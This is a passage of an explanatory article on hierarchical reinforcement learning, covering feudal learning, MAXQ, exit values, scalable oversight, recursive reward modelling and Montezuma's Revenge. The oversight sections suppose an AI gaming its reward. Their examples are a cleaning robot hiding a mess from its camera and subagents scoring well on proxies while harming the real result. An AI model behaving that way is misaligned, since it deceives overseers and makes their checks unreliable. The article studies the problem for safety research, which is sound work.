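This is reasonable evidence that the idea works, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is. Dayan and Hinton say they made little effort to tune the learning parameters and ask readers to interpret the results with care. They don't report the number of training runs. They credit exploration for the feudal system's speed late in training, but their baseline had no exploration bonus, so a flat agent with one might have closed some of the gap.

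### Routes the hierarchy misses

The trained system generally chose correct moves, except on the right-hand side of the barrier and in some places where the division of the maze interfered. At 3-(8,5), for example, it went north although south was better. That square is on the southern border of its quarter, so one step south would have taken the agent into the next quarter. But the top manager has one set of values for the whole quarter, so it cannot give a border square its own command.

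Dayan and Hinton considered a related problem more serious. Where the agent goes next depends on its exact square, but an upper manager receives only the region the agent is in. If a wall runs through that region, the same command may be easy to carry out on one side and hard on the other. The manager's problem is then no longer Markov, because its state doesn't determine what is likely to happen next, and they warned that this can make the task insoluble. They suggested combining their system with a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects such places and switches to a finer grid there.

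Information hiding can also make the system miss a shortcut, because a sub-manager that received its super-manager's command could sometimes do better by bypassing its own manager. But if every sub-manager received all the commands above it, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze, and the hierarchy would serve no purpose.

Reward hiding is also somewhat wasteful, since each sub-manager must learn to obey every command it might receive, including those no good plan would use. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the method to be most useful where the tasks change. They also thought it needed a natural way to divide up the states, which a maze has and many problems lack. In an undergraduate project, *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems*, Robertson (2005) tried to adapt the method to a more complicated grid with several competing needs and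 found it inefficient.

### Whether the levels settle down

Dayan and Hinton did not prove that their managers would converge on good tables. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich objected that the algorithm suits one specific kind of problem and "does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy". He also analysed how training each subtask on its own reward can leave the overall policy suboptimal.

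Later work has proved convergence for simpler versions. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2023) shows that in a two-level hierarchy, the top level's transition probabilities and rewards vary smoothly with the subagent's policy. If that policy settles, the top level's problem settles too, and Q-learning at the top converges with probability 1. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves convergence while both levels are still learning and affecting each other. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the top level's learning rate shrink faster than the subagent's, so that the subagent has time to adapt to each change in the commands. In a test on a small grid, the hierarchy reached the same total reward as ordinary Q-learning.

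Neither proof resolves Dayan and Hinton's main worry, because in both the top level receives the full state and there is no information hiding. Convergence also does not guarantee the best solution to the task. Manenti and Iannelli describe convergence to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither level can improve by its own measure while the other stays fixed, and the subagent's measure is whatever reward the designers chose.

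The task reward also may not need to be hidden completely from the subagent. Dayan and Hinton mention independent work by Jameson, who trained two-level systems to balance a pole. In one version the lower level earned reward for following the upper level's commands, and in the other both levels received the same reward from the world. Both versions learned very effectively. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains the subagent on both the task reward and a reward for following goals. When Manenti and Iannelli gave their subagent some of the task reward in the grid test, the hierarchy converged faster.

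## The taxi problem: subtasks solved well and a task solved badly

A hierarchy can do its task badly even when all its levels have converged and every subagent does its own part as well as possible. In 2000, Dietterich explained how this happens when he presented MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides the task into subtasks and the system learns how to carry out each one and when to call it. His main example is a taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger.

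### The taxi and its subtasks

The taxi drives on a 5 by 5 grid with a few walls. Four of the squares are named red, green, blue and yellow. The passenger starts at one named square and has to get to one of them, and both the start and the destination vary at random between episodes. The taxi can move one square north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. Each action gives a reward of −1, a successful delivery adds 20, and an illegal attempt to pick up or put down gives −10. There are 25 squares for the taxi, 5 places for the passenger (the named squares and the taxi itself) and 4 destinations, which makes 500 states.

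Dietterich divides the job into four subtasks:

| Subtask | It ends when | It can call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the whole task is complete | Get, Put |
| Get | the passenger is in the taxi | Navigate, Pickup |
| Put | the passenger is at the destination | Navigate, Putdown |
| Navigate(t) | the taxi is at the named square t | North, South, East, West |

The subtasks work like subroutines in a computer program. Get and Put share Navigate, so the taxi only has to learn the way to the red square once. Each subtask learns its own policy, which makes it a subagent of the parent task that calls it.

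The programmer also gives each subtask a pseudo-reward, which arrives when the subtask ends and depends on the state it ended in. Until then, the subagent receives the environment's reward. MAXQ hides less reward from its subagents than the feudal maze learner does, since a MAXQ subagent receives the environment's penalties for its moves. But its reward stops when its subtask ends, so Get, for example, receives none of the 20 points for delivering the passenger it picked up.

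### How a value splits

MAXQ stores its estimates in pieces. If subtask i is running in state s and calls a, which may be a smaller subtask or a single action, the value of that choice is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the system can expect while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it can expect between the end of a and the end of i. If a is a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way, and so on down to a single move.

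Suppose the taxi is one square south of red, where a passenger is waiting to go to blue. The best plan takes one move, a pickup, seven more moves and a putdown. These ten actions cost 10 points and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. In MAXQ that value is the sum of four terms:

- V(North) = −1, for the move to red.
- C(Navigate(red), North) = 0, because the taxi has then arrived.
- C(Get, Navigate(red)) = −1, for the pickup.
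- C(Root, Get) = 12, for the delivery: 20 points minus eight actions.

If a new wall made the trip from red to blue three squares longer, only the last of these terms would change, to 9. The other terms concern fetching the passenger, which the wall would not affect.

This sum excludes pseudo-rewards. Dietterich gives each subtask two completion tables, one with the pseudo-reward and one without it. The subtask uses the first table to choose its actions, and its parent uses the second to estimate the value of calling the subtask. With only one table that included the pseudo-reward, the parent would count rewards that the environment never gives.

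### Two meanings of "best"

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a hierarchy's policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy can express. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls, even if it doesn't suit what the parent does next.

Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges, with probability 1, to a recursively optimal policy. All the levels can learn at once, provided that the lower ones eventually settle. This result is firmer than what the feudal method had, but recursive optimality is the weaker standard. Dietterich gives the example of someone who has to buy milk and film. The nearest shop is the best place to buy milk, but a more distant shop that sells both may make the whole trip shorter.

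The same thing can happen in a room with two doors. Suppose a robot has to leave the room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building, and each step earns −1. The near door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. The far door is 5 steps away, and the goal is 2 steps beyond it. The top-level agent calls one subagent to leave the room and another to go to the goal.

With a pseudo-reward of zero at both doors, the first subagent earns −3 by the near door and −5 by the far one, so it learns to use the near door. The second subagent then takes the shortest route from there, which takes 10 steps. Both subagents do their subtasks perfectly, but the robot takes 13 steps when it could have taken 7.

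More training will not help. The top-level agent can learn that its plan is worth −3 − 10 = −13, but the hierarchy gives it only one way to leave the room.

### Paying for the right exit

To make the subagent account for where each door leads, we can set the pseudo-reward at each door to the value of standing there, which is −10 at the near door and −2 at the far one. Leaving by the near door then earns −3 − 10 = −13, and leaving by the far door earns −5 − 2 = −7. The subagent learns to use the far door, and the robot reaches the goal in 7 steps. Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, this added reward is meant to change it.

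The repair requires knowing the exit values, and finding them means solving the rest of the task. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values, solves the hierarchy, corrects the guesses and solves it again. The algorithm reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated solving can take as long as learning the task without a hierarchy.

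The repair also makes the subagent harder to reuse. Suppose the goal moves, so that it is now 2 steps from the near door and 10 from the far one. These are the total steps the robot takes if the subagent keeps the policy it has learned:

| Pseudo-reward at the doors | Original goal | Moved goal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13 | 5 |
| Exit values for the original goal | 7 | 15 |
| Exit values for the current goal | 7 | 5 |

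After the move, the subagent with no exit values does well, but only by luck. The one with the old exit values does worse than it would without them. To do well both before and after the move, the subagent needs new exit values and a new policy whenever the goal changes, even though the room and its doors stay the same.

A programmer can avoid some of this by replacing the single subtask with two, "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door". Neither depends on the goal, so both remain reusable, and the top-level agent can compare −3 − 10 with −5 − 2. Dietterich similarly suggests a small set of subtasks that differ only in their pseudo-rewards, from which the learning algorithm picks. The problem cannot arise when a subtask has only one possible end state, which may be why, as he notes, earlier work had missed it. A separate subtask for each exit is practical only if there are few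 exits, because each one adds a policy to learn and an option for the parent to try.

### Pseudo-rewards that go wrong

In his experiments, Dietterich used a simpler rule. He gave a pseudo-reward of zero to the end states that counted as success and a large penalty, such as −100, to all others. This worked well on his test problems, but it does not solve the two-door problem, because both doors count as success. It also depends on a correct definition of success, which he found easy to get wrong.

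He illustrates this with two adjoining rooms, where the goal is in the right-hand one. The left-hand subtask ends when the robot leaves its room. A programmer might naturally define the right-hand subtask to succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in the right-hand room a door is closer than the goal, so the subagent there learns to leave. The top-level agent then has to call the left-hand subagent, which sends the robot back. The robot goes back and forth forever, and both subagents succeed every time. The loop disappears if the right-hand subtask succeeds only when the robot reaches the goal.

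Another case arose in a larger maze of hallways and intersections designed by Ron Parr. One subtask was to leave a hallway and enter an intersection. Unless the subtask's definition required a different intersection from the one where the robot had started, the subagent would learn to take one step backwards, because that was the quickest way to finish.

A bad pseudo-reward can reduce the robot's total reward by any amount. Suppose the square in front of one door carries a penalty of L, and the programmer, wanting the robot to use that door, sets a pseudo-reward of −10L for leaving by the other. The recursively optimal subagent will accept the loss of L, however large L is.

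If two doors are equally near, the subagent has no reason to prefer either, but the choice may matter to its parent. Dietterich's proof needs a fixed rule for breaking such ties, because otherwise the parent's problem could keep changing. He advises programmers to choose pseudo-rewards so that all of a subtask's best policies suit the parent equally well.

### What each subtask can ignore

Given these problems, it may seem odd that Dietterich chose the weaker standard on purpose. He did so because a subagent that takes no account of what happens after its subtask can also ignore much of the present state. He calls this state abstraction, and it decides whether MAXQ is worth using at all. An ordinary Q-learner on the taxi grid stores 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. MAXQ without state abstraction stores 14,000, and with it 632:

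| Part of the hierarchy | Values without abstraction | Values with abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Six single actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

The table shrinks most for Navigate. The route to the red square is the same whether or not the taxi has a passenger, so the table needs only one value for each combination of 25 positions, 4 targets and 4 moves, or 400 values in total.

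Root needs fewer values for a different reason. Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's square, wherever the taxi started. The reward after that depends only on where the passenger was waiting and where they are going, which gives 16 combinations. Dietterich compares such subtasks to funnels, because they lead from many starting states to a few end states. This saving requires an undiscounted task. With discounting, a longer drive to the passenger would make the later delivery worth less, so the taxi's starting square would matter.

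Exit values would undo some of these savings. In the two-door building, the subagent that leaves the room can ignore the goal only if its pseudo-reward does not depend on the goal.

Sometimes the reward forces a subtask to track part of the state that it could otherwise ignore. In Dietterich's example, a taxi loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel before delivering the passenger. Navigate cannot refuel, so the fuel level should not affect its choice of route. But the loss arrives during one of its moves, and a table that leaves out the fuel level cannot predict it. His solution is for the programmer to divide the task reward, so that Navigate receives the −1 for each move and Root, which decides when to refuel, receives the −20. He thought this would be easy in most problems, and left open how a system could learn to do it.

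### Results against ordinary Q-learning

For the main experiment, Dietterich made the taxi harder to control. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and to one side or the other the rest of the time. Once the taxi had moved one square from the pickup point, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. He averaged the results of 100 training runs for each version of the learner.

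Every version of MAXQ did better than flat Q-learning at the start. Without state abstraction, MAXQ took longer than flat Q-learning to converge because it had many more values to learn. With abstraction, it reached the best policy the hierarchy allows after about 40,000 actions, while flat Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to do equally well.

The flat learner then kept improving until it reached the optimal policy, which this hierarchy cannot express. When the passenger changes destination, Navigate keeps driving to the old one, because a subtask runs until it ends. Dietterich removed this limit by first training the subtasks for a while without interruption, then gradually letting the system choose again from the top after every move. MAXQ with abstraction then also reached optimal performance, without extra exploration. That change would not help in the two-door building, because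 the top-level agent there has nothing else to choose.

These results are more convincing than those of the feudal experiment, because Dietterich tuned each learner's settings separately and with some care. But the comparison also reflects the programmer's prior knowledge. The hierarchy prevents MAXQ from trying to put down a passenger it hasn't picked up, while the flat learner has to learn not to do this from penalties. The taxi problem also avoids the main weakness of recursive optimality, because each subtask leaves the taxi in one particular place, so the learner can't choose a wrong exit.

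The second test was a 10-by-10 maze with 100 possible goals, which Leslie Kaelbling had designed for an earlier hierarchical method. MAXQ with abstraction converged about three times as fast as the flat learner, but its final routes were about one move longer on average, even when it chose again after every move. Without abstraction, it was again much slower than the flat learner. In Parr's hallway maze, every feature of the state mattered, so MAXQ could abstract away almost nothing and needed 52,043 values, while flat Q-learning needs fewer than 16,704.

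### Later work on the stronger standard

Parr's method already reached hierarchically optimal policies, but it merged the whole hierarchy into a single decision problem and so did not learn a separate value for each subtask. Andre and Russell wanted to keep both hierarchical optimality and the savings from state abstraction. Their *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents a language in which a programmer writes part of an agent's program and leaves some choices for the agent to learn. Their *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2002) then shows how agents written in a similar language, an extension of Lisp, can ignore irrelevant parts of the state and still learn the best policy the program allows. On two variants of the taxi task, they report that agents learned better policies faster and that skills transferred from one problem to another.

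This line of work adds a third part to the value of an action, the exit value, which covers everything after the current subtask ends. In the two-door room, the first step towards the near door is worth −1 for the step, −2 for the rest of the way out and −10 for what follows, or −13 in total. The first step towards the far door is worth −1 − 4 − 2 = −7. These sums are the same as in the repair with pseudo-rewards, but the system learns the exit values from experience, so the programmer does not have to guess them.

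An exit value can depend on almost anything in the rest of the task, so representing it could again require the large tables that abstraction removed. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) reduces this problem by building a subtask's exit values from the Q-functions at the levels above it. However, the subagent's choices still depend on the larger task, and a change in that task can make the subagent's old policy wrong.

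Only some subtasks need the stronger standard. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a MAXQ designer can meet that standard where it matters by passing the relevant part of the state to a subtask as a parameter. In the two-door building, the subagent that leaves the room would receive the goal's position and learn a separate policy for each position. The taxi's Navigate subtask does not need the passenger's destination when driving to the pickup, because every route it could take ends at the same square.

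## The 2016 proposal to use hierarchy for supervising AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested using hierarchies to save the time of the people who judge a system's work, whereas Dayan, Hinton and Dietterich had used them to make learning faster or easier to reuse. The paper describes five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend. One is scalable oversight, the problem of making a system behave well when people can check only a small part of what it does.

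The proposal's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training attempt, so the designers have to use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

These signals usually agree with a detailed inspection, but a robot can score well on them while making mistakes that an inspection would catch. It might cover a mess with something its camera can't see through, or throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers. Asking people whether they have lost anything would catch the second mistake, but the robot can't ask about every object it picks up.

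### Learning from a few detailed judgements

Amodei and colleagues give most space to semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent receives its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts at the task, but the designers want it to do well on all of them. The rewarded attempts may be chosen at random or by the agent.

A hidden reward gives the agent less information than a sparse one. In a game with sparse rewards, the agent still learns that a move earned zero, whereas an attempt that nobody has judged could have earned any reward.

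The simplest method is to learn only from the judged attempts. If a person judges one attempt in a hundred, the agent needs about a hundred times as many attempts. A better method is to train a model that predicts the reward and use its predictions to score the unjudged attempts. The agent can also use those attempts to learn how its environment works, which requires no reward.

In the office, the robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that visible dirt is also a useful predictor and is easier to check. It would also have to learn when these predictors fail. Hiding a mess under the rug improves the user's first reaction but not the detailed evaluation, so a robot trained this way should learn to avoid it, but only if the detailed evaluations sometimes include looking under the rug.

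A year later, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), whose authors included Amodei and Christiano, showed that a learned reward model could reduce the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. The method did not require a hierarchy, so a hierarchy meant to save human judgements should be compared with an agent that has such a model.

### How a hierarchy could save judgements

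The passage on hierarchical reinforcement learning is only a few sentences long. It describes the two-level loop, except that subagents may have subagents of their own. Applied to human oversight, the argument has four steps:

1. A person judges the result of the whole task, and this judgement is the top-level agent's reward.
2. The top-level agent takes a small number of abstract actions and does not have to learn how to carry them out, so it may be able to learn from very sparse rewards.
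3. The subagents need much more feedback, because they have to learn the details. They get it from synthetic rewards that the levels above them define, which take no human time.
4. The system as a whole can therefore learn from a small number of human judgements.

Suppose that only a person can check whether the lock with twenty choices has opened, while sensors at the checkpoints train the subagent. With a checkpoint after every five choices, the hierarchy would need about 256 human checks, against about a million for a flat agent playing at random. But a hierarchy with too many top-level decisions can need more human checks than the flat agent. With a checkpoint after every two choices, it would need about 10 billion.

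Step 2 also doesn't establish that sparse rewards require few judgements. An agent that receives one score at the end of each attempt has a sparse reward, but if it needs a million attempts, a person has to give a million scores. In most experiments a computer calculates the score automatically, so the number of attempts matters less. For the argument to work, the top-level agent must learn from few judged attempts or use a reward model to score the others. A designer could combine hierarchy with semi-supervised learning.

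### What the argument assumes

The system needs good subgoals, but many tasks lack natural divisions like an office's rooms and jobs. For tasks that are hard to break up, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes having specialists rule out wrong answers instead of each taking a part of the task.

The designers also need an automatic way to check whether a subagent has completed its subtask. They can use a scale to check whether a bin is empty, but checking whether the robot put aside everything that might belong to someone takes the same kind of judgement that the hierarchy was supposed to reduce. If they use a dirt detector to reward the subagent that cleans the floor, they are again relying on the easily measured signal they were worried about, now at the subagent's level. They could ask a person to check each subtask, but 20 subtasks a night would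 add 20 judgements.

The top-level agent's reward also has to reflect everything people care about. If the user inspects the floor but never notices broken vases, no level of the system has a reason to avoid breaking them. Even a complete inspection may not correct the subagent responsible. Suppose the user finds a broken vase in the meeting room and gives the night's work a low score. That score goes to the top-level agent, which only gave the command to clean the room. The subagent that broke the vase has already received its full reward for a clean floor. The top-level agent might learn to leave the meeting room dirty, but it can't ask for more careful cleaning unless the designers have given it a command for that.

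### The footnote about subagents

Amodei and colleagues recognised part of this problem in a footnote. They write that subagents may take actions that "don't serve top-level agent's real goals", just as people may worry that the top-level agent's actions don't serve human goals. They call the analogy intriguing and suggest that hierarchical reinforcement learning may have useful parallels with several aspects of AI safety.

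The analogy holds in that both supervisors delegate with limited information. A person can't check every decision the top-level agent makes, and the top-level agent doesn't choose or review every movement of its subagents. In both cases, the agent doing the work learns from a proxy for what the level above is trying to achieve, and it can score higher on that proxy while making the real result worse.

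This suggests a way to study human supervision of AI in simulation. Researchers could build a hierarchy, let the task reward stand for what people want, and measure how much of that reward is lost when the subagents pursue their synthetic rewards. They could repeat the experiment thousands of times without asking anyone for a judgement.

But the experiment is possible only because the top-level agent's goal is a formula that a computer can evaluate. If a subagent goes wrong, the designers can compute the task reward for its actions and add it to the subagent's training. They can't do the same for the top-level agent, because nobody has a formula for everything people want. So a remedy that works for subagents may not work when a person supervises an AI.

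We can also learn little from the analogy about differences in ability. Designers can choose how capable each level of a hierarchy is, but they can't do much about the limits of a human judge supervising a more capable system. Also, if the top-level agent has the wrong goal, subagents that serve it perfectly will only help it reach that goal.

### Recursive reward modelling

In the 2016 version of the problem, people know how to evaluate the result but can't do it often. Researchers now often use the term "scalable oversight" for a harder problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the term to the 2016 paper but describes the problem as supervising systems that may be more capable than the evaluator. Asking for fewer judgements does not help if the evaluator can't tell a good result from a bad one.

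*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to improve the judgements themselves. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. In the proposed method, recursive reward modelling, the person trains a first agent, A₁, in this way. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a second agent, A₂, which later helps evaluate A₃, and so on.

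One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Having a person read a whole novel for every judgement would be slow and expensive, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people train the helpers with reward modelling too.

Both proposals involve several levels of agents, but they divide up different things:

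| | Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers divide | The task | The evaluation of the result |
| What a lower agent does | Carries out a subtask | Helps a person judge another agent's work |
| What a lower agent learns from | Synthetic reward for completing its subtask | A reward model trained on human feedback |
| What people should save | The number of judgements | The effort and expertise each judgement takes |
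| A lower agent's job in the novel example | Writing a chapter | Summarising the plot |

If a hierarchy of subagents wrote the novel, a person would still have to read all of it to judge the top-level agent. With recursive reward modelling, a single agent could write the novel, and the helpers would make it easier to judge.

Leike and colleagues also suggest combining the two by splitting the reward model into levels that match those of the agent. For the novel, people would give low-level feedback on spelling, fluency and tone, and high-level feedback on plot and characters. Each part of the reward model would train the corresponding level of the agent. Unlike in the 2016 passage, the subagents would learn from human feedback, so people would have more to judge.

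The main assumption of recursive reward modelling is that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this by comparison with a computer science problem, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. This can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

The helpers must also cover every important aspect of the result. If no helper checks the novel for plagiarism, for example, the writing agent may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the first left out.

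They leave open whether errors build up from one agent to the next. If A₁ misses certain flaws, A₂ may learn to produce them, and A₂ then helps judge A₃. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a similar chain, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model in the next step. They treat each step as a contest between an overseer and the system it oversees, and calculate when the chain succeeds and how many steps make success most likely. They measured how ability affects the outcome of single contests in four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code, but their analysis of the whole chain is theoretical.

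The evidence that AI helpers improve human judgement is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone, but also cites work in which the benefit depended heavily on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists recursive reward modelling among proposals for oversight. For agents in real use, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, or against rewarding individual steps of an agent's reasoning.

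### Whether anyone has tested the oversight claim

A direct test would compare a hierarchy with a flat agent that has a learned reward model, giving each the same fixed number of human judgements of finished work. In the hierarchy, all of these judgements would go to the top-level agent. People would then inspect the work of both in detail, looking especially for faults that the automated rewards miss. No such experiment appears to have been published as of October 2026.

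Amodei and colleagues called hierarchy a "particularly promising approach to oversight" but proposed no experiments on it. The experiments they suggested were all on semi-supervised learning. These would start with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and give the reward on a random 10% of attempts.

Later work on hierarchy has mostly studied how well agents learn when a computer supplies the task reward. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the top-level agent still learns from the environment's accumulated reward. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024) trains its top-level agent on comparisons between attempts, a common form of human feedback, but generates these comparisons from the task reward because collecting them from people would cost too much.

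Research on oversight has concentrated on other methods. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the field lacks a systematic way to compare its proposals. They offer a benchmark, but demonstrate it only on debate.

Two experiments test part of the claim. In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to cross mazes of 16 rooms while avoiding lava. The top-level agent made about 10 to 12 choices per maze, such as going to the room to the north, and each choice took about five steps to carry out. After every attempt, an expert checked whether the agent had reached the target and, if it hadn't, gave the correct subgoal for each top-level choice. The subagents learned from synthetic rewards for leaving by the right door, so the expert never had to correct individual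 steps.

The number of corrections rose quickly and then levelled off as the agent began to succeed. A hierarchy like Kulkarni and colleagues', trained without an expert, did not reach a comparable success rate even with many more training steps. This is good evidence that feedback on the top level alone can be enough to train a hierarchy.

However, the subagents learned slowly, so attempts kept failing, and the expert had to correct more top-level choices than in a version where the expert also taught the subagents. Step 3 of the 2016 argument leaves out this extra work, which arises when people have to judge the top-level agent while its subagents are still incompetent. Training the subagents first could reduce it.

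Le and colleagues also calculated how much effort the expert needs to teach both levels. For a task of 100 steps, divided into ten subtasks of ten steps, they bounded the effort of teaching the hierarchy at no more than 30% of the bound for a flat learner, if correcting one decision and making one check each take one unit of effort. But the expert must also check the result of every attempt, and the hierarchy doesn't reduce that effort. The experiment also differs from the 2016 proposal in that its expert has to know the right plan, while the proposal only needs someone who can recognise a good result.

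*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a less demanding form of human feedback. An annotator compares two subgoals chosen by the top-level agent and says which is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons and is used to train the top-level agent. The subagent is rewarded for reaching its subgoals, so errors in the human feedback don't affect its reward.

Without feedback, the system needed an average of 3,522 attempts to learn its task perfectly. With ten comparisons per 100 attempts, or about 180 in total, it needed 1,820. Increasing this to 50 comparisons every 25 attempts, or roughly 2,800 in total, lowered the average only to 1,406, so a few comparisons were enough for most of the benefit.

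A program supplied most of these comparisons, usually by preferring the subgoal closer to the final goal. Zhou and colleagues also tried human annotators on two tasks and found similar learning speeds, but with only one training run per task. On several tasks, a flat agent trained on comparisons rarely learned effectively, but it also differed from MENTOR in other ways, so the hierarchy may not be the reason. The comparisons judged subgoals instead of finished work, and the tasks had goals that a computer could measure exactly, such as pushing a block to a marked position. None of the tasks involved a failure that stays hidden until someone inspects the work, like the mess under the rug.

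## Montezuma's Revenge: subgoals in a game that almost never pays

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player guides an explorer through rooms of traps and treasure. It became a standard test for sparse rewards because the first deep reinforcement learning agents scored almost nothing on it, though they played many other Atari games well. The maze and taxi learners received their position as a few numbers, but these agents received only the screen images. To use a hierarchy, researchers first had to decide what a subgoal should be when the state is an image.

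### A long way to the first points

In the first room, the agent earns 100 points for collecting a key and another 300 for opening a door with it. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the route into eight milestones that the agent must complete in order: reach the foot of a ladder, climb it, cross a rope, descend to the key, take the key, return to a door, unlock it and leave the room. The agent earns no points until the fifth. A fall from a platform or a collision with a skull ends the attempt. If random play completed each milestone one time in ten, it would collect the key in one attempt out of 100,000.

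The best-known early agent was DQN (deep Q-network), which uses a neural network to estimate Q values from screen images. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a score of 0 for DQN and an average of 4.16 for Gorila, a version of DQN that ran on many machines at once. That average is equivalent to collecting the key about once in 24 games. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes DQN's failure to its exploration, which never reached a rewarding state.

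### Reward for reaching an object

Kulkarni and colleagues called their own system h-DQN, because both of its levels are deep Q-networks. Its subgoals are objects on the screen, such as a ladder, a door or the key. The top-level agent receives the last four frames of the game and picks an object. The subagent receives the same frames, plus a mask that marks the object's position, and controls the explorer until it reaches the object or the game ends. Each level learns its own value function:

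Q₁(s, a; g) = E[ r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′; g) ]

Q₂(s, g) = E[ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ + γ max Q₂(s″, g′) ]

E is the expected value. The first function is the subagent's and the second is the top-level agent's. In the first, r is the synthetic reward the subagent gets for reaching the object g. In the second, f₁ to fₙ are the points the game awards during the n steps in which the subagent pursues g, and s″ is the state where the subagent stops.

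Suppose the top-level agent chooses a ladder, then the key, then the door, and the subagent reaches all three. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiment, the first choice is worth 0 + 0.99 × (100 + 0.99 × 300), or about 393 points. A flat agent with the same γ discounts at every action. If it needs 200 actions to open the door, the door's 300 points are worth only about 40 at the start.

Training had two phases. In the first, which lasted about 2.3 million steps, the top level picked objects at random while the subagent practised reaching them. This phase needed no points from the game. In the second, both levels learned together for another 2 million steps. By then the subagent could reach some of the objects, which reduced non-stationarity. The subagent also explored less when pursuing a given object as its success rate for that object rose.

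By the end of training, h-DQN scored around 400 points per game, the most available in the first room. It mastered easy targets first, such as the middle ladder and the right-hand door, and only then the key and the bottom ladders. In one test run, the top-level agent chose the key immediately, and the explorer ran into the skull. The agent then chose the bottom-right ladder, which was worth no points but made the key easier to reach, followed by the key and the top-right door. The subagent reached all three.

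The designers supplied much of this by hand. They built a custom object detector for the game, because finding objects in images without supervision was still an open problem. They also chose objects as the subgoals and counted a subgoal as reached when the explorer touched the object. DQN and Gorila had none of this information, so comparing their scores can't separate the benefit of having two levels from that of knowing where the ladders are. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that playing the whole game would require automatic object discovery, a short-term memory and a way to interrupt a subgoal.

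They also ran a smaller test that relied less on hand-picked subgoals. It used a chain of six states, where an agent earned 1 for visiting the far end before returning to the exit and 0.01 for going straight to the exit. Each move away from the exit failed half the time. With every state available as a subgoal, the hierarchy averaged a reward of about 0.13, while ordinary Q-learning got only 0.01. But ordinary Q-learning had no synthetic reward or exploration bonus, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the second level either.

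Some researchers still use the first room in this way. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the learned top-level agent with a planner and uses the same network design for the subagent as h-DQN. The planner uses five facts about the room that the researchers defined, four about the explorer's location and one about the key. The highest possible score is still 400.

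### Subgoals as directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues wanted the top-level agent to invent its own subgoals. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the top level turns each screen image into an internal state, a list of numbers that the network learns to compute. A subgoal is a direction in the space of those numbers. The directions have no preset meanings, but some acquire a recognisable use. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, one made the subagent swim up for air.

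The subagent earns synthetic reward when the internal state moves in the chosen direction. With time steps in brackets, the reward is

r(t) = (1/c) Σ cos( s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i) ), summed over i = 1 to c

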